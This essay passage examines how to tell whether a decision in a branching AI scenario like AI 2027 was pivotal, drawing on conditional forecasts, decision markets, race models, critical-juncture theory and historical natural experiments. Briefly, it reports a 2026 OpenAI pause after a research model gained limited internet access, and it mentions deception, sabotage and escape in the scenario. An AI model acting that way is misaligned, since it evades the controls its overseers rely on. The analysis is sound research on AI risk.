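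A low score for a branch point means that learning the decision would tell the forecaster little. The reason depends on how likely each option is and how far the forecast moves, which a reader has to check separately. The interviews also probably missed improbable decisions, because interviewers asked for events with at least a 10 per cent chance. The verified slowdown in *AI 2040*, which its team gives 3 to 15 per cent, might not have qualified.

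### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

A high score doesn't show that a decision matters either. McCaslin and colleagues note that the links in their trees can be causal but need not be, and the interviewers didn't ask. In the laboratory example, the decision was also evidence about the problem. That still matters if the engineers judge the problem less well than before. Suppose that it is still tractable with probability 0.3, but that they now slow down with probability 0.7 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. An outsider can then work out what each choice would reveal:

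1. The laboratory has a tractable problem and slows down with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It has an intractable problem and slows down with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
2. It therefore slows down with probability 0.42, and half of that comes from tractable problems.
3. After slowing down, the chance of a good outcome is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.50.
4. The laboratory has a tractable problem and races with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. It has an intractable problem and races with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
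5. It therefore races with probability 0.58, and only 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.155, of that comes from tractable problems.
6. After racing, the chance of a good outcome is (0.155 × 0.5) + (0.845 × 0.05), or about 0.12.

Both conditional forecasts are correct, but the gap between them is 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38, about twice the true effect of 0.195. The choice's score also rises from about 4 to about 15 per cent of the maximum because the choice carries evidence, although the effect of slowing down is unchanged.

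The error can go the other way. Companies may slow down mainly when something has frightened them, and frightening discoveries are more common when the problem is hard. Reversing the engineers' tendencies gives the last row of this table:

| How the laboratory decides | Good outcome after slowing | Good outcome after racing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It slows more often if the problem is tractable (0.7 against 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
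| A fair coin decides | 0.38 | 0.185 | 0.195 |
| It slows more often if the problem is intractable (0.3 against 0.7) | 0.29 | 0.275 | 0.02 |

In the last case, comparing the forecasts makes slowing down look almost useless, although imposing it still doubles the chance of a good outcome. Better forecasters wouldn't solve the problem, because even one who knew the whole tree perfectly would report the gap of 0.02.

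Public forecasting sites have carried conditional questions about AI policy. On Metaculus, 11 forecasters gave a treaty on AI between America and China a 1 per cent chance if America banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5 per cent chance if it didn't. They may have thought that a ban would make a treaty harder to reach, or that it would be a sign of hostility that made a treaty unlikely anyway. The two forecasts don't show which explanation is right. America did meet the question's condition for a ban or forced sale, and no treaty followed. Metaculus annulled the 5 per cent forecast, since only the forecast whose condition is met can be checked against the outcome.

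In another pair, 28 forecasters at Metaculus estimated a 3 per cent chance that someone would pause the training of a language model because of a dangerous capability if a model passed a test of autonomous replication, and a 1 per cent chance if none did. In both pairs, the treaty or pause is the outcome being forecast. Such forecasts help to judge whether a decision is likely and what might prompt it, but to test a claim that the decision is pivotal, forecasters would have to estimate the chance of survival with and without the treaty or pause.

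Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) comes closer, with four pairs of questions about extinction by 2100 depending on whether one of the institute's warning signs appears. *AI 2040*'s team estimated outcomes under each plan, but as its own judgement, not as questions that anyone will score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more work of this kind, with forecasts organised around how AI's path would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. The wording of the questions would matter a great deal. "If America and China sign a treaty in 2029" may lead forecasters to imagine the frightened or friendly governments that would sign one. To estimate the effect of the treaty itself, they could be asked what would happen "if America and China signed a treaty in 2029, with everything before it unchanged", but they would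 then have to disregard what a signing suggests about the governments, and nobody could check whether they did.

### Betting on a decision

In a conditional market, traders bet money on the same kind of forecast. A contract might pay one dollar if the outcome is good, with all bets refunded unless the laboratory slows down. A second market would do the same for racing. If traders were well informed, the contracts for the first row of the table would cost about 50 and 12 cents.

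In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the use of such markets for decisions to his own 1999 article. He later called a form of government that relies on these markets "futarchy". Voters or shareholders would agree on what counts as success, and the market prices would show which policy to choose.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 post by the blogger Dynomight, argues that prices in a conditional market reflect both the effect of a decision and what the decision would reveal. Suppose the chair of Tesla's board is thinking of firing Elon Musk, and a trader expects a slightly better replacement. The trader has also heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and wants to ruin him. A firing would make the rumour more believable, and a chair with that motive might go on to damage the company. The trader would therefore bet on a lower share price if Musk is fired, even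 though they believe the firing itself would raise it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the general point in 2015, with an example in which a third fact affects both who wins an American election and whether there is a nuclear attack.

Letting the market decide avoids relying on a chair with hidden motives, but Dynomight's second example shows that this can fail too. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a market, and when trading ends the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other.

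Coin A is the better choice, but a trader can safely pay 90 cents for coin B if traders are likely to learn the truth about it before trading ends. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it, and the trader will collect a dollar. If B always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A, and the trader will get the 90 cents back. The same reasoning would favour any policy that could prove either excellent or useless.

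*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how a user of the betting site Manifold set up markets on two coins, A and B. The user promised to reveal the nature of coin B a day before trading ended. Traders knew that A was more likely to land heads, but they still bid B far above it. After the user revealed B's nature, the markets closed at the right prices.

Hanson accepts the result and disputes how much it matters. He had warned since 1999 that prices go wrong when new information arrives after traders set them but before someone decides. To close that gap, he proposes that the organisation let people with inside information trade and announce the time of the decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the right moment will come, each possible moment can have its own market with "wait" as one of the options.

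Applied to the laboratory, this remedy works on paper. Suppose that the engineers' private knowledge consists of one test, which encourages them with probability 0.7 if the problem is tractable and 0.3 if it isn't. If they trade on the result before the decision, everybody learns it from the prices:

- After an encouraging test, the prices for slowing and racing should be 0.50 and 0.275, a gap of 0.225.
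- After a discouraging test, they should be 0.29 and 0.12, a gap of 0.17.

The probability of an encouraging test is 0.42, so the average gap is (0.42 × 0.225) + (0.58 × 0.173) = 0.195, which is the true effect. The choice no longer gives any information, as long as the managers know nothing beyond the test and have no hidden motives.

A frontier AI company would struggle to meet these conditions. Its engineers would have to trade on some of its most valuable secrets, and its managers would have to decide on the announced day even if they learned something new the night before. A market on human extinction has a further problem, because a trader who correctly bet that extinction would happen could never collect the winnings.

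A reader of Dynomight's post offered a partial defence, arguing that the distortion is largest for options that look unlikely to win, because traders can bid on them with little risk of having to keep the bet. Overpaying becomes dangerous once an option is about to win. The prices might therefore still identify the best option even when they exaggerate the differences between options. That would be enough for somebody who only has to choose, but it wouldn't support a claim that the choice is pivotal, which depends on the size of the difference.

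### Deciding at random

The surest fix is to make some of the decisions at random. Suppose a laboratory decides by fair coin in 5 per cent of cases, and the organiser refunds the bets in all other cases. The prices should then settle at 0.38 and 0.185, because the result of a coin flip is unrelated to the problem and so gives no evidence about it.

Randomness also removes an incentive to misreport. Suppose option A is correctly priced at 0.80, while option B is priced at 0.30 and an expert knows it should be 0.75. If the organisation always picks the higher price, an expert who honestly raises B to 0.75 earns nothing, because A wins and the organiser cancels the bets on B. An expert who raises B to 0.81 makes B win and is well paid, because 0.81 is much closer to the correct price than 0.30 was, but the organisation ends up with the worse option.

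*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that rules which always pick the best forecast can fail in this way, however the organiser scores the forecasters. According to the summary in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that, to restore honesty, every option must have some chance of selection and the organiser must divide each reward by that chance. Dynomight also offers a proof that no system of payments can work by itself if the organiser cancels bets whenever the price is too low. If two traders disagree about the policy only in what would happen in the cancelled cases, they would expect the same payments and so make the same bids.

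Choosing at random means sometimes taking the worse option. If the laboratory used a coin toss 5 per cent of the time, it would race because of the coin in 2.5 per cent of all cases, which would lower the chance of a good outcome by 0.025 × 0.195, or about 0.005. A company with a thousand small decisions could easily accept that. For a decision that comes only once, somebody has to be willing to race because of a coin toss, and the test would still produce only one result.

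Making the random share smaller requires larger rewards. In this example, each option's market counts only one time in forty, so the organiser has to multiply the rewards by forty to keep the same incentive. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that tiny probabilities make the payments vary greatly and expose the organiser to very large losses in the worst case.

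Tossing the coin in a tabletop exercise instead avoids most of these costs, though the result then depends on the facilitator's rulings.

### Searching thousands of runs

Researchers can also impose the choice in a computer model and run it thousands of times. Scenario discovery uses these runs, rather than a writer's judgment, to choose which scenarios to tell. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes it as using algorithms to find the sets of future conditions under which a policy may fail. Bryant and Robert Lempert, both of RAND, published the standard account in 2010.

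One test examined a proposal that America should get 25 per cent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert, 2008) explains the model, which balances supply and demand in both markets. Nobody knew what the new technologies would cost, so the researchers varied the inputs together across the whole range they thought plausible and looked for the combinations that made the policy expensive.

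EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the 2010 analysis on the original data. There are 882 runs, of which 89 are cases of interest, the expensive ones. The algorithm starts with a box around all the runs. At each step it peels a thin slice off one edge, choosing a slice that leaves a larger share of expensive runs inside, as *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) also describes. The analyst then picks one of the boxes along the way by weighing two measures:

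- Density is the share of runs inside the box that are expensive.
- Coverage is the share of all expensive runs that fall inside the box.

Peeling as far as possible produced a box with a density of 100 per cent, but it contained only about half of the expensive runs and needed limits on six inputs. A looser box needs only three:

| Input | Range tried | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of cheap plant material, in million tons | 450 to 998 | below 756 |
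| Price of plant material once the cheap supply runs out, in dollars per ton | 90 to 200 | above 150 |
| Fall in fuel use when the price rises by 10 per cent | 2 to 8 per cent | below about 4 per cent |

This box holds 95 runs, of which 68 are expensive, a density of 72 per cent. Those 68 are 76 per cent of all 89 expensive runs, which is the box's coverage. Outside it, only 21 of 787 runs are expensive. The scenario worth telling is therefore one in which cheap plant material is scarce, the alternative is costly and drivers keep buying fuel. Repeating the search on ten random samples of the runs identified all three inputs every time.

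The same search can test a branch point if the decision is one of the inputs. Running the laboratory's tree 2,000 times, with half the runs slowing down and 30 per cent of the problems tractable, would give about 565 good outcomes. Three possible boxes around them are:

| Box | Runs | Good outcomes | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory slows down | 1,000 | 380 | 38% | 67% |
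| The problem is tractable | 600 | 390 | 65% | 69% |
| Both | 300 | 240 | 80% | 42% |

Tractability separates good outcomes from bad ones much better than the laboratory's decision does. This table gives a writer reason to tell a story about the difficulty of the problem as well as the decision. Leaving out the decision would still be wrong, because it is the only one of the two that anybody controls. Because the computer assigns the decision independently of tractability, comparing 380 good outcomes in 1,000 with 185 in 1,000 gives the decision's true effect, 0.195.

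That figure is true only inside the model. The number of runs of each kind reflects how the analyst sampled them, not how likely they are. If half the problems in the runs were tractable instead of 30 per cent, the same comparison would give 0.225. The search also can't find anything the model leaves out. Lempert warns that his model shows only the year 2025 and ignores incentives to develop new technology. Creating a market for new technology was one of the policy's aims, so the model may miss part of the effect the policy's supporters hoped for.

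### Models of AI races

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes the same approach for AI policy. Analysts would generate thousands of futures, rather than predict the few most likely ones, and look for policies that do well in almost all of them. Recent models of AI races are more traditional, with one main set of assumptions and some variations.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies compete, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same share of computing power for this research at all three, to serve their joint interest, they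 take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent.

In Gan's model, companies race because the winner gets a commercial prize and each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. If one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. This matters for the six-to-four vote in *AI 2027*, because it makes a single company's restraint a weak branch point and a rule for everyone a strong one. Outside audits don't slow the race in the model, since each company still gains as much from speeding up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

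Much of the 71-point gap between 75 and 4.1 per cent comes from the model's inputs rather than from a measurement of a pivotal decision. Gan took both the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and presents them as illustrations. He then adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies in the model chose to race at that speed. The model adds a mechanism and, given those assumptions, an estimate of what a common rule would do, but it provides no independent evidence that racing is as dangerous as the AI Futures Project thinks.

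Whether slowing down lowers or raises the risk also depends on an assumption. In the model, slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. But slowing down also means more months spent running dangerous systems. Gan shows that a slower race would be riskier if all the danger came from running these systems, at a rate that didn't depend on how capable they were. A sceptic and a supporter of a slowdown could use this result to find out where they disagree.

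Gan mostly varied the inputs one at a time. If the race takes less than about 13 months, or racing carries a risk below about 12 per cent, the companies don't choose the assumed speed, however strong the competition. But changing one input at a time can miss combinations. The renewable energy policy became expensive mainly when three conditions held together, and an analyst who changed only one of them could have judged it fairly safe. A scenario discovery search could use Gan's existing model to find out whether a common rule has a similar weakness.

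Models of this kind also assume that companies weigh danger against speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people make this trade-off. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The researchers had also planned to compare games with different levels of risk, but the data didn't support the difference they had predicted.

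Results from volunteers in a simple game may not apply to company boards, and a failed prediction doesn't prove that risk makes no difference. But if companies respond more to their position in the race than to the danger, better evidence of danger may not lead to a vote to slow down. A committee that is two months ahead and one that is two months behind would then have the same options but different chances of choosing each, and a scenario with a single fork shows only one of those committees.

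## What do real turning points show about single decisions?

Historians study decisions that had real consequences, unlike those made by volunteers in a game or companies in a model. But historians see each decision only once. If a river town builds a flood wall in 1950 and is thriving in 1970, nobody can observe how it would have done without the wall. The town's single history also doesn't show how likely it was to thrive with the wall, because it may have been lucky.

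Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They can try to work it out from documents, find a similar place that decided differently, or find cases in which chance largely determined which alternative occurred.

### Critical junctures

Many political scientists describe the history of institutions as long stretches in which little can change, broken by short periods, called critical junctures, in which a lot can. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) complained that their colleagues used the term loosely, and defined a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest".

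Both parts of the definition are comparisons. The period has to be short compared with how long its effects last, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the next year. Choices also have to matter more during the period than before or after it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people could still change course for about two months after the committee's vote, so by this definition the juncture is the whole autumn, and the vote is one of several choices in it.

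Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that scholars name the institution for which a period is critical, since a crisis can remake a country's political parties without changing its constitution. They don't count tipping points as critical periods. At a tipping point, pressure has built for years until an event sets off the change. Someone acting at the last moment might have delayed the change, but it had been growing more likely all along.

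To compare rival candidates, they suggest a score:

criticalness = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) ÷ (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁ ÷ *T*₀)

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is the length of the juncture, and *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Taking the logarithm of the times keeps ancient events from scoring highly just because they are old. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula as an aid to thought and don't expect historians to calculate it. It shows why a decision made years before the outcome that raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6 can be more critical than one made on the last day that raised it from 0.9 to 0.95.

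Their main example is Germany in January 1933, the month before Hitler became chancellor. They rely on the historian Henry Ashby Turner, who concluded that about a dozen men decided the outcome and that all of them were free to choose differently. A military regime was still possible, though a return to full democracy was not. One month of choices led to a regime that lasted twelve years, so *T*₁ ÷ *T*₀ is 144 and its logarithm is about 5. If the probability of a Nazi regime rose from 0.2 to 0.8 that month (invented figures), the score is about 2.4.

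The jump from *P*₀ to *P*₁ differs from the effect of a decision because it compares the chances before and after the decision instead of the chances under each option. Suppose a town has a 0.8 chance of thriving with a flood wall and a 0.2 chance without one, so the wall's effect is 0.6. If the council is evenly split, the town's chance before the vote is 0.5, and a vote to build raises it by 0.3. If the council was already 90 per cent likely to build, the chance before the vote is 0.74, and the same vote raises it by only 0.06. Like a low score for value of information, a small jump doesn't show that the decision hardly mattered. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* makes the related complaint that work on critical junctures lacks a theory of causality, so it is hard to know what scholars mean when they call an event a critical juncture.

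### The customs official and the judges

Capoccia and Kelemen also compare two possible turning points in the history of European law. One is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958 and let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested the procedure, and the governments that signed the treaty didn't foresee its effects. It gave the Court a steady flow of cases, national judges an ally in disputes at home, and people who wanted to change national policy a new way to sue. Each group's use of the procedure encouraged the others, and European law grew into something close to a constitution.

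The other candidate is a pair of rulings from 1963 and 1964, in which the Court decided that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides national law. These rulings were necessary for everything that followed, and a storyteller would rather set a scene in the courtroom than at a customs official's desk. But the Court had a lasting interest in making such rulings and many chances to do so. If it had decided otherwise in 1963, it might well have reached the same position a few years later. National courts and governments didn't fully accept the rulings until 1979 anyway.

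This is a case of reconvergence. A step can be necessary for an outcome even if the decision to take it on a given day makes little difference, because someone would take it later. Leaving out Article 177 would probably have had a more lasting effect, since the Court couldn't have created the procedure by itself.

### Crises that changed nothing

Most scholars find critical junctures by starting from a major change and working back to its origin. Capoccia and Kelemen object that this leaves out crises in which change was possible but didn't happen. Capoccia's research on Europe between the world wars includes democracies that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed.

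Surviving democracies help show whether a decision was fatal. Suppose that twelve democracies faced a strong fascist party and four collapsed, all after their governments had offered the fascists seats in the cabinet. If all eight survivors refused to make such an offer, it is reasonable to suspect that the offer was fatal. But if six of the eight made the same offer, then ten democracies made it and only four of them collapsed, and the two that refused are too few for a useful comparison.

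Comparing countries also provides evidence about some of the paths not taken, because one government may have chosen an option that its neighbour rejected. But governments watch each other, which complicates the comparison. A prime minister facing fascists in 1936 knew what had happened in Germany in 1933, and may have chosen differently because of it.

### Six tests and the Cuban missile crisis

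When no comparable case exists, a historian has to argue about what would have happened if the decision had been different. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy considered an air strike but chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. The question for historians is whether an air strike would have led to nuclear war.

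Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a volume that includes a chapter on this crisis, proposed six tests for such a claim. Applied to the air strike, they work roughly like this:

1. **Clarity.** The claim has to say what changes and what follows. "American aircraft bomb the missile sites in the third week of October, and someone uses a nuclear weapon by the end of the year" is clear enough to argue about.
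2. **Logical consistency.** The steps of the argument have to be compatible. Nobody can assume both that the strike destroyed every missile and that a surviving crew fired one.
3. **Historical consistency.** The change should alter as few known facts as possible. Kennedy's advisers argued for an air strike and the armed forces had planned one, so little else has to be different.
4. **Theoretical consistency.** The argument should fit well-established ideas about how people behave. Theories of deterrence suggest that Khrushchev would have held back, since America had far more nuclear weapons. Theories about how organisations lose control in a crisis point the other way.
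5. **Statistical consistency.** It should fit known frequencies. Nuclear powers have since fought each other on a small scale without using nuclear weapons, as India and Pakistan did in 1999, but there are very few such cases.
6. **Projectability.** The same reasoning should predict something that can be checked elsewhere. If local commanders under pressure act without orders, there should be other signs of it. There is one from the same crisis, since Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow.

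By these tests, the case that Kennedy could have chosen the air strike is very strong. The evidence about what would have followed is much weaker, and supports "might have led to nuclear war" better than "would have". The tests rule out bad arguments, but they don't show how likely an outcome was.

A counterfactual can fail the test of historical consistency, also called the minimal-rewrite rule, even when its first change seems small. Suppose someone claims that Richard Nixon would have ordered the air strike if he had won the 1960 election, which was close enough for a few votes to change the result. Nixon would then have been president in April 1961, when Cuban exiles with American backing landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed. If he had sent American troops to help them, Fidel Castro's government might have fallen, and there would have been no missiles in Cuba to bomb in October 1962.

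Capoccia and Kelemen conclude from this rule that the best alternatives to study are those that the people involved considered and narrowly rejected, because the records may contain as much about the rejected options as about the chosen one. They also conclude that a longer gap between the decision and the outcome makes it less plausible that everything else stayed equal.

The vote in *AI 2027* easily passes the test of a small change, since only two members have to switch sides to change the result. The two endings meet the test less well if alignment is easier in one than in the other, because they would then differ in something that was already true before the vote, as well as in the vote itself.

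### Which near misses experts accept

Careful people can apply these tests and still disagree, because they judge the evidence partly by the theories they already hold. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) asked experts on world politics about moments when history had supposedly almost gone another way. They tended to reject a near miss that threatened their preferred explanation of the past, a defence he called "I was not almost wrong". They were more willing to accept one that let them say a mistaken forecast had been almost right. Both tendencies were strongest in experts who liked simple explanations and firm conclusions.

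Detailed imagination can loosen such habits, but it can also make people's probability estimates inconsistent. In part of *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to estimate how likely a peaceful end to the missile crisis had been at successive points, and separately how likely the more violent endings had been. At any one point, the two probabilities should add up to 1. Experts who first divided the violent endings into more specific kinds, such as a war confined to the Caribbean and one that spread further, judged those endings more likely, and the totals rose above 1.

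If someone gives peace a probability of 0.7, all the violent endings together can have only 0.3. But each violent ending seems believable when described separately, and the small probabilities given to several of them can easily add up to 0.5. Thinking through alternatives is a good way to correct the belief that whatever happened had to happen, but the alternatives may have been less likely than they come to seem.

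### When a leader dies by chance

Chance sometimes changes who is in charge without changing anything else. Ordinary changes of leader are poor evidence of a leader's effect on growth, because a recession can make a president lose an election and also affect later growth. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) therefore looks at 57 national leaders since the Second World War whose deaths in office, from natural causes or accidents, had little to do with the economy in their timing.

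They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after it. Growth differs between any two such periods, so they asked whether it differed more than usual. It did, and the variance of these differences was 31 per cent higher than chance alone would produce. In the countries concerned, growth had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from year to year. If the quality of one leader is unrelated to that of the next, the size of the leaders' influence is

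√(0.31 × 0.06² ÷ 5) ≈ 0.015.

A leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, that makes a country about 16 per cent richer than it would have been under an average leader.

The result came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points. In democracies, a leader's death made no detectable difference to growth. The effect was clearest where autocrats had no political parties or legislature to restrain them. China grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent a year after his death. But some successors did better and others did worse, so the average change in growth after a leader's death was close to zero.

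As a check, Jones and Olken moved the dates of the deaths back by five or six years and found nothing unusual, which suggests that the deaths, rather than an earlier trend, explain the result. They also found that inflation changed after autocrats died. They found no unusual change in wars, but wars are so rare that 57 deaths might not be enough to detect one.

The main limit of using leaders' deaths to study a single decision is that a death replaces a person. Mao's successors made thousands of decisions that he would have made differently, and the growth figures measure their combined effect. The average effect across leaders also doesn't identify which leaders mattered. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. We can therefore know that leaders matter in general without being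 able to say whether a particular one did, and the same is probably true of decisions.

### Assassins who missed

In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall early because bad weather had grounded his plane and he had to catch a train. Thirteen minutes later, a bomb that would probably have killed him went off. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) treats events like these as a natural experiment, because once someone has fired the gun or set off the bomb, whether the leader dies is largely luck. Comparing countries that had an assassination with countries that didn't would be misleading, since assassins tend to strike in troubled times.

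They searched newspaper archives and found 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. The countries where the leader died and those where he survived had looked similar the year before in level of democracy, involvement in war, and the leader's age and time in office. Of the eight characteristics they compared, only population differed noticeably, which could easily happen by chance.

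A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to happen under the country's rules rather than through a coup or similar upheaval. There were signs of these effects ten years later. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no such effect on institutions. Small armed conflicts became more intense after a successful assassination than after a failed one, and there was weaker evidence that large wars ended sooner.

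So chance events at the top can change a country's path, at least where one person holds most of the power. This is a serious objection to the view that deep social forces settle everything. The size of the effect matters just as much. A story about an attack on a dictator might have one ending in which he dies and democracy follows, and another in which he lives and the dictatorship continues. Its readers would see an effect close to 100 points, while the average effect was 13.

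The study also separates a choice node, whether the assassin attacks, from the chance node that follows, whether the leader dies. Jones and Olken tried to estimate how much of the 13 points came from deaths and how much from failed attempts, but this comparison is less reliable because it uses years without any attempt. Most of it came from deaths, though failed attempts seemed to make democracy slightly less likely.

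Suppose that a successful assassination raises the chance of democracy by 10 percentage points and a failed attempt lowers it by 3. About a quarter of serious attempts succeed, so the average effect of an attempt is (0.25 × 10) − (0.75 × 3), or 0.25 points. With these illustrative figures, whether the bullet kills matters a great deal, but the decision to fire it hardly changes the odds of democracy. A writer who placed the branch point at the assassin's decision would be crediting that decision with an effect that depends on luck.

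### Marking AI 2027 against events

A scenario about the near future can also face a test against history, as its dates come up. The parts of a branching scenario differ in how far this is possible:

| Part of the scenario | What can be compared with it |
|---|---|
| Shared storyline | Dated events and measurements |
| Signposts | Whether they appear, and whether they come before the danger |
| The decision | Who really decides in such cases, on what evidence and how |
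| Ending after the option taken | Later events, if the world reached a similar branch point |
| Ending after the other option | Nothing directly |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project checked their own scenario's predictions for 2025. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated that overall progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

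The individual results varied widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a well-known programming test would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The company reached a value of $500 billion by October, whereas a leading company in the story reached that value in June. Most predictions without numbers were on pace, including one that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but often be unreliable in use.

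The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting them all equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. But seven of the fifteen concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by subject first, which gives between 58 and 66 per cent. They think capabilities are a better guide to progress than computing power, which is a sensible reason, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the method before seeing the results. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the period from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of fitting into 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

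Some predictions were too vague to score. One reader pointed out that companies in the story update their models "frequently," with no indication of how often. The reader also asked which company was supposed to be ahead, since different companies led in different areas.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the race is closer than the story assumed, and a smaller lead reduces what the committee's vote at the branch point could achieve.

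A good record on revenue and test scores is a reason to trust the team's account of how fast AI develops, but it doesn't show what the vote in October 2027 would change. The predictions the team graded end in 2025.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Real companies have meanwhile made decisions that resemble the one in the story. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, according to Axios (2026) in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. A broader pause followed in September. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause can be set beside the slowdown ending:

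| | OpenAI, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The company | A joint committee of company and government, by six votes to four |
| Evidence | A model had gained limited internet access | Signs of deception and sabotage that fell short of proof |
| What changed first | Training and evaluation of the most capable models stopped | The AI kept running under tighter restrictions |
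| How long | 20 September to 1 October | A delay of about three months |

The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop work for a time even while its competitors continue. They are weaker evidence about the choice in the story, because an eleven-day pause sets a company back far less than a three-month one, and people can agree more easily about a model that has reached the internet than about a worrying pattern in a model's internal activity. Companies could make many short pauses and still refuse a long one.

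Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had continued training in September. An uneventful autumn would fit equally well with the view that the pause prevented something serious and the view that there was nothing serious to prevent. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people who expect AI systems to escape human control will see a near miss, while those who don't will see an ordinary technical fault.

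The pause's most lasting effect may have been the rules that followed it. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually test their containment, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If those rules last two years, their effects will have lasted more than sixty times as long as the pause. That would count towards a high score on Capoccia and Kelemen's measure, but only if the pause made the rules more likely. OpenAI could have adopted the same rules after the incident without pausing training.

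## How do readers understand alternative endings?

Readers of a branching scenario usually decide in an evening, with little to go on except the story, whether one decision changed the course of events, a question historians can spend years on. Psychologists have studied several of the judgements readers make, mostly using stories of a paragraph or two. Their results suggest that readers will often overestimate how much the choice at the branch point affected the outcome.

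### Which events people undo

After a bad outcome, people imagine how it could have been avoided, and they keep changing the same kinds of event. In their norm theory of 1986, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed that an event brings its own alternatives to mind, some more readily than others. If a man dies in a car crash after taking an unusual route home, people tend to say "if only he had gone the usual way". They rarely wish that the other driver had set off a minute later, though that would also have saved him.

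Deliberate actions are especially easy to undo in the imagination. In an experiment by Vittorio Girotto, Paolo Legrenzi and Antonio Rizzo (1991), a man driving home from work meets several delays, including an obstruction on the road and his own decision to stop at a bar. He arrives too late to help his wife, who has had a heart attack. When asked to change something so that the story ended differently, participants mostly removed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

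An event can be easy to undo without mattering much. Suppose that stopping at the bar delayed the man by ten minutes and the obstruction by fifteen, and that his wife needed help twenty minutes sooner. She would have lived only if he had both skipped the bar and found the road clear.

When people imagine how events could have gone differently, they also change actions more often than failures to act, and improper actions more often than proper ones. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the vote to keep using an AI system after the safety team has warned against it is a deliberate and apparently improper act. Readers who imagine a different outcome will therefore probably change the vote before they change the technical facts that made the system hard to align.

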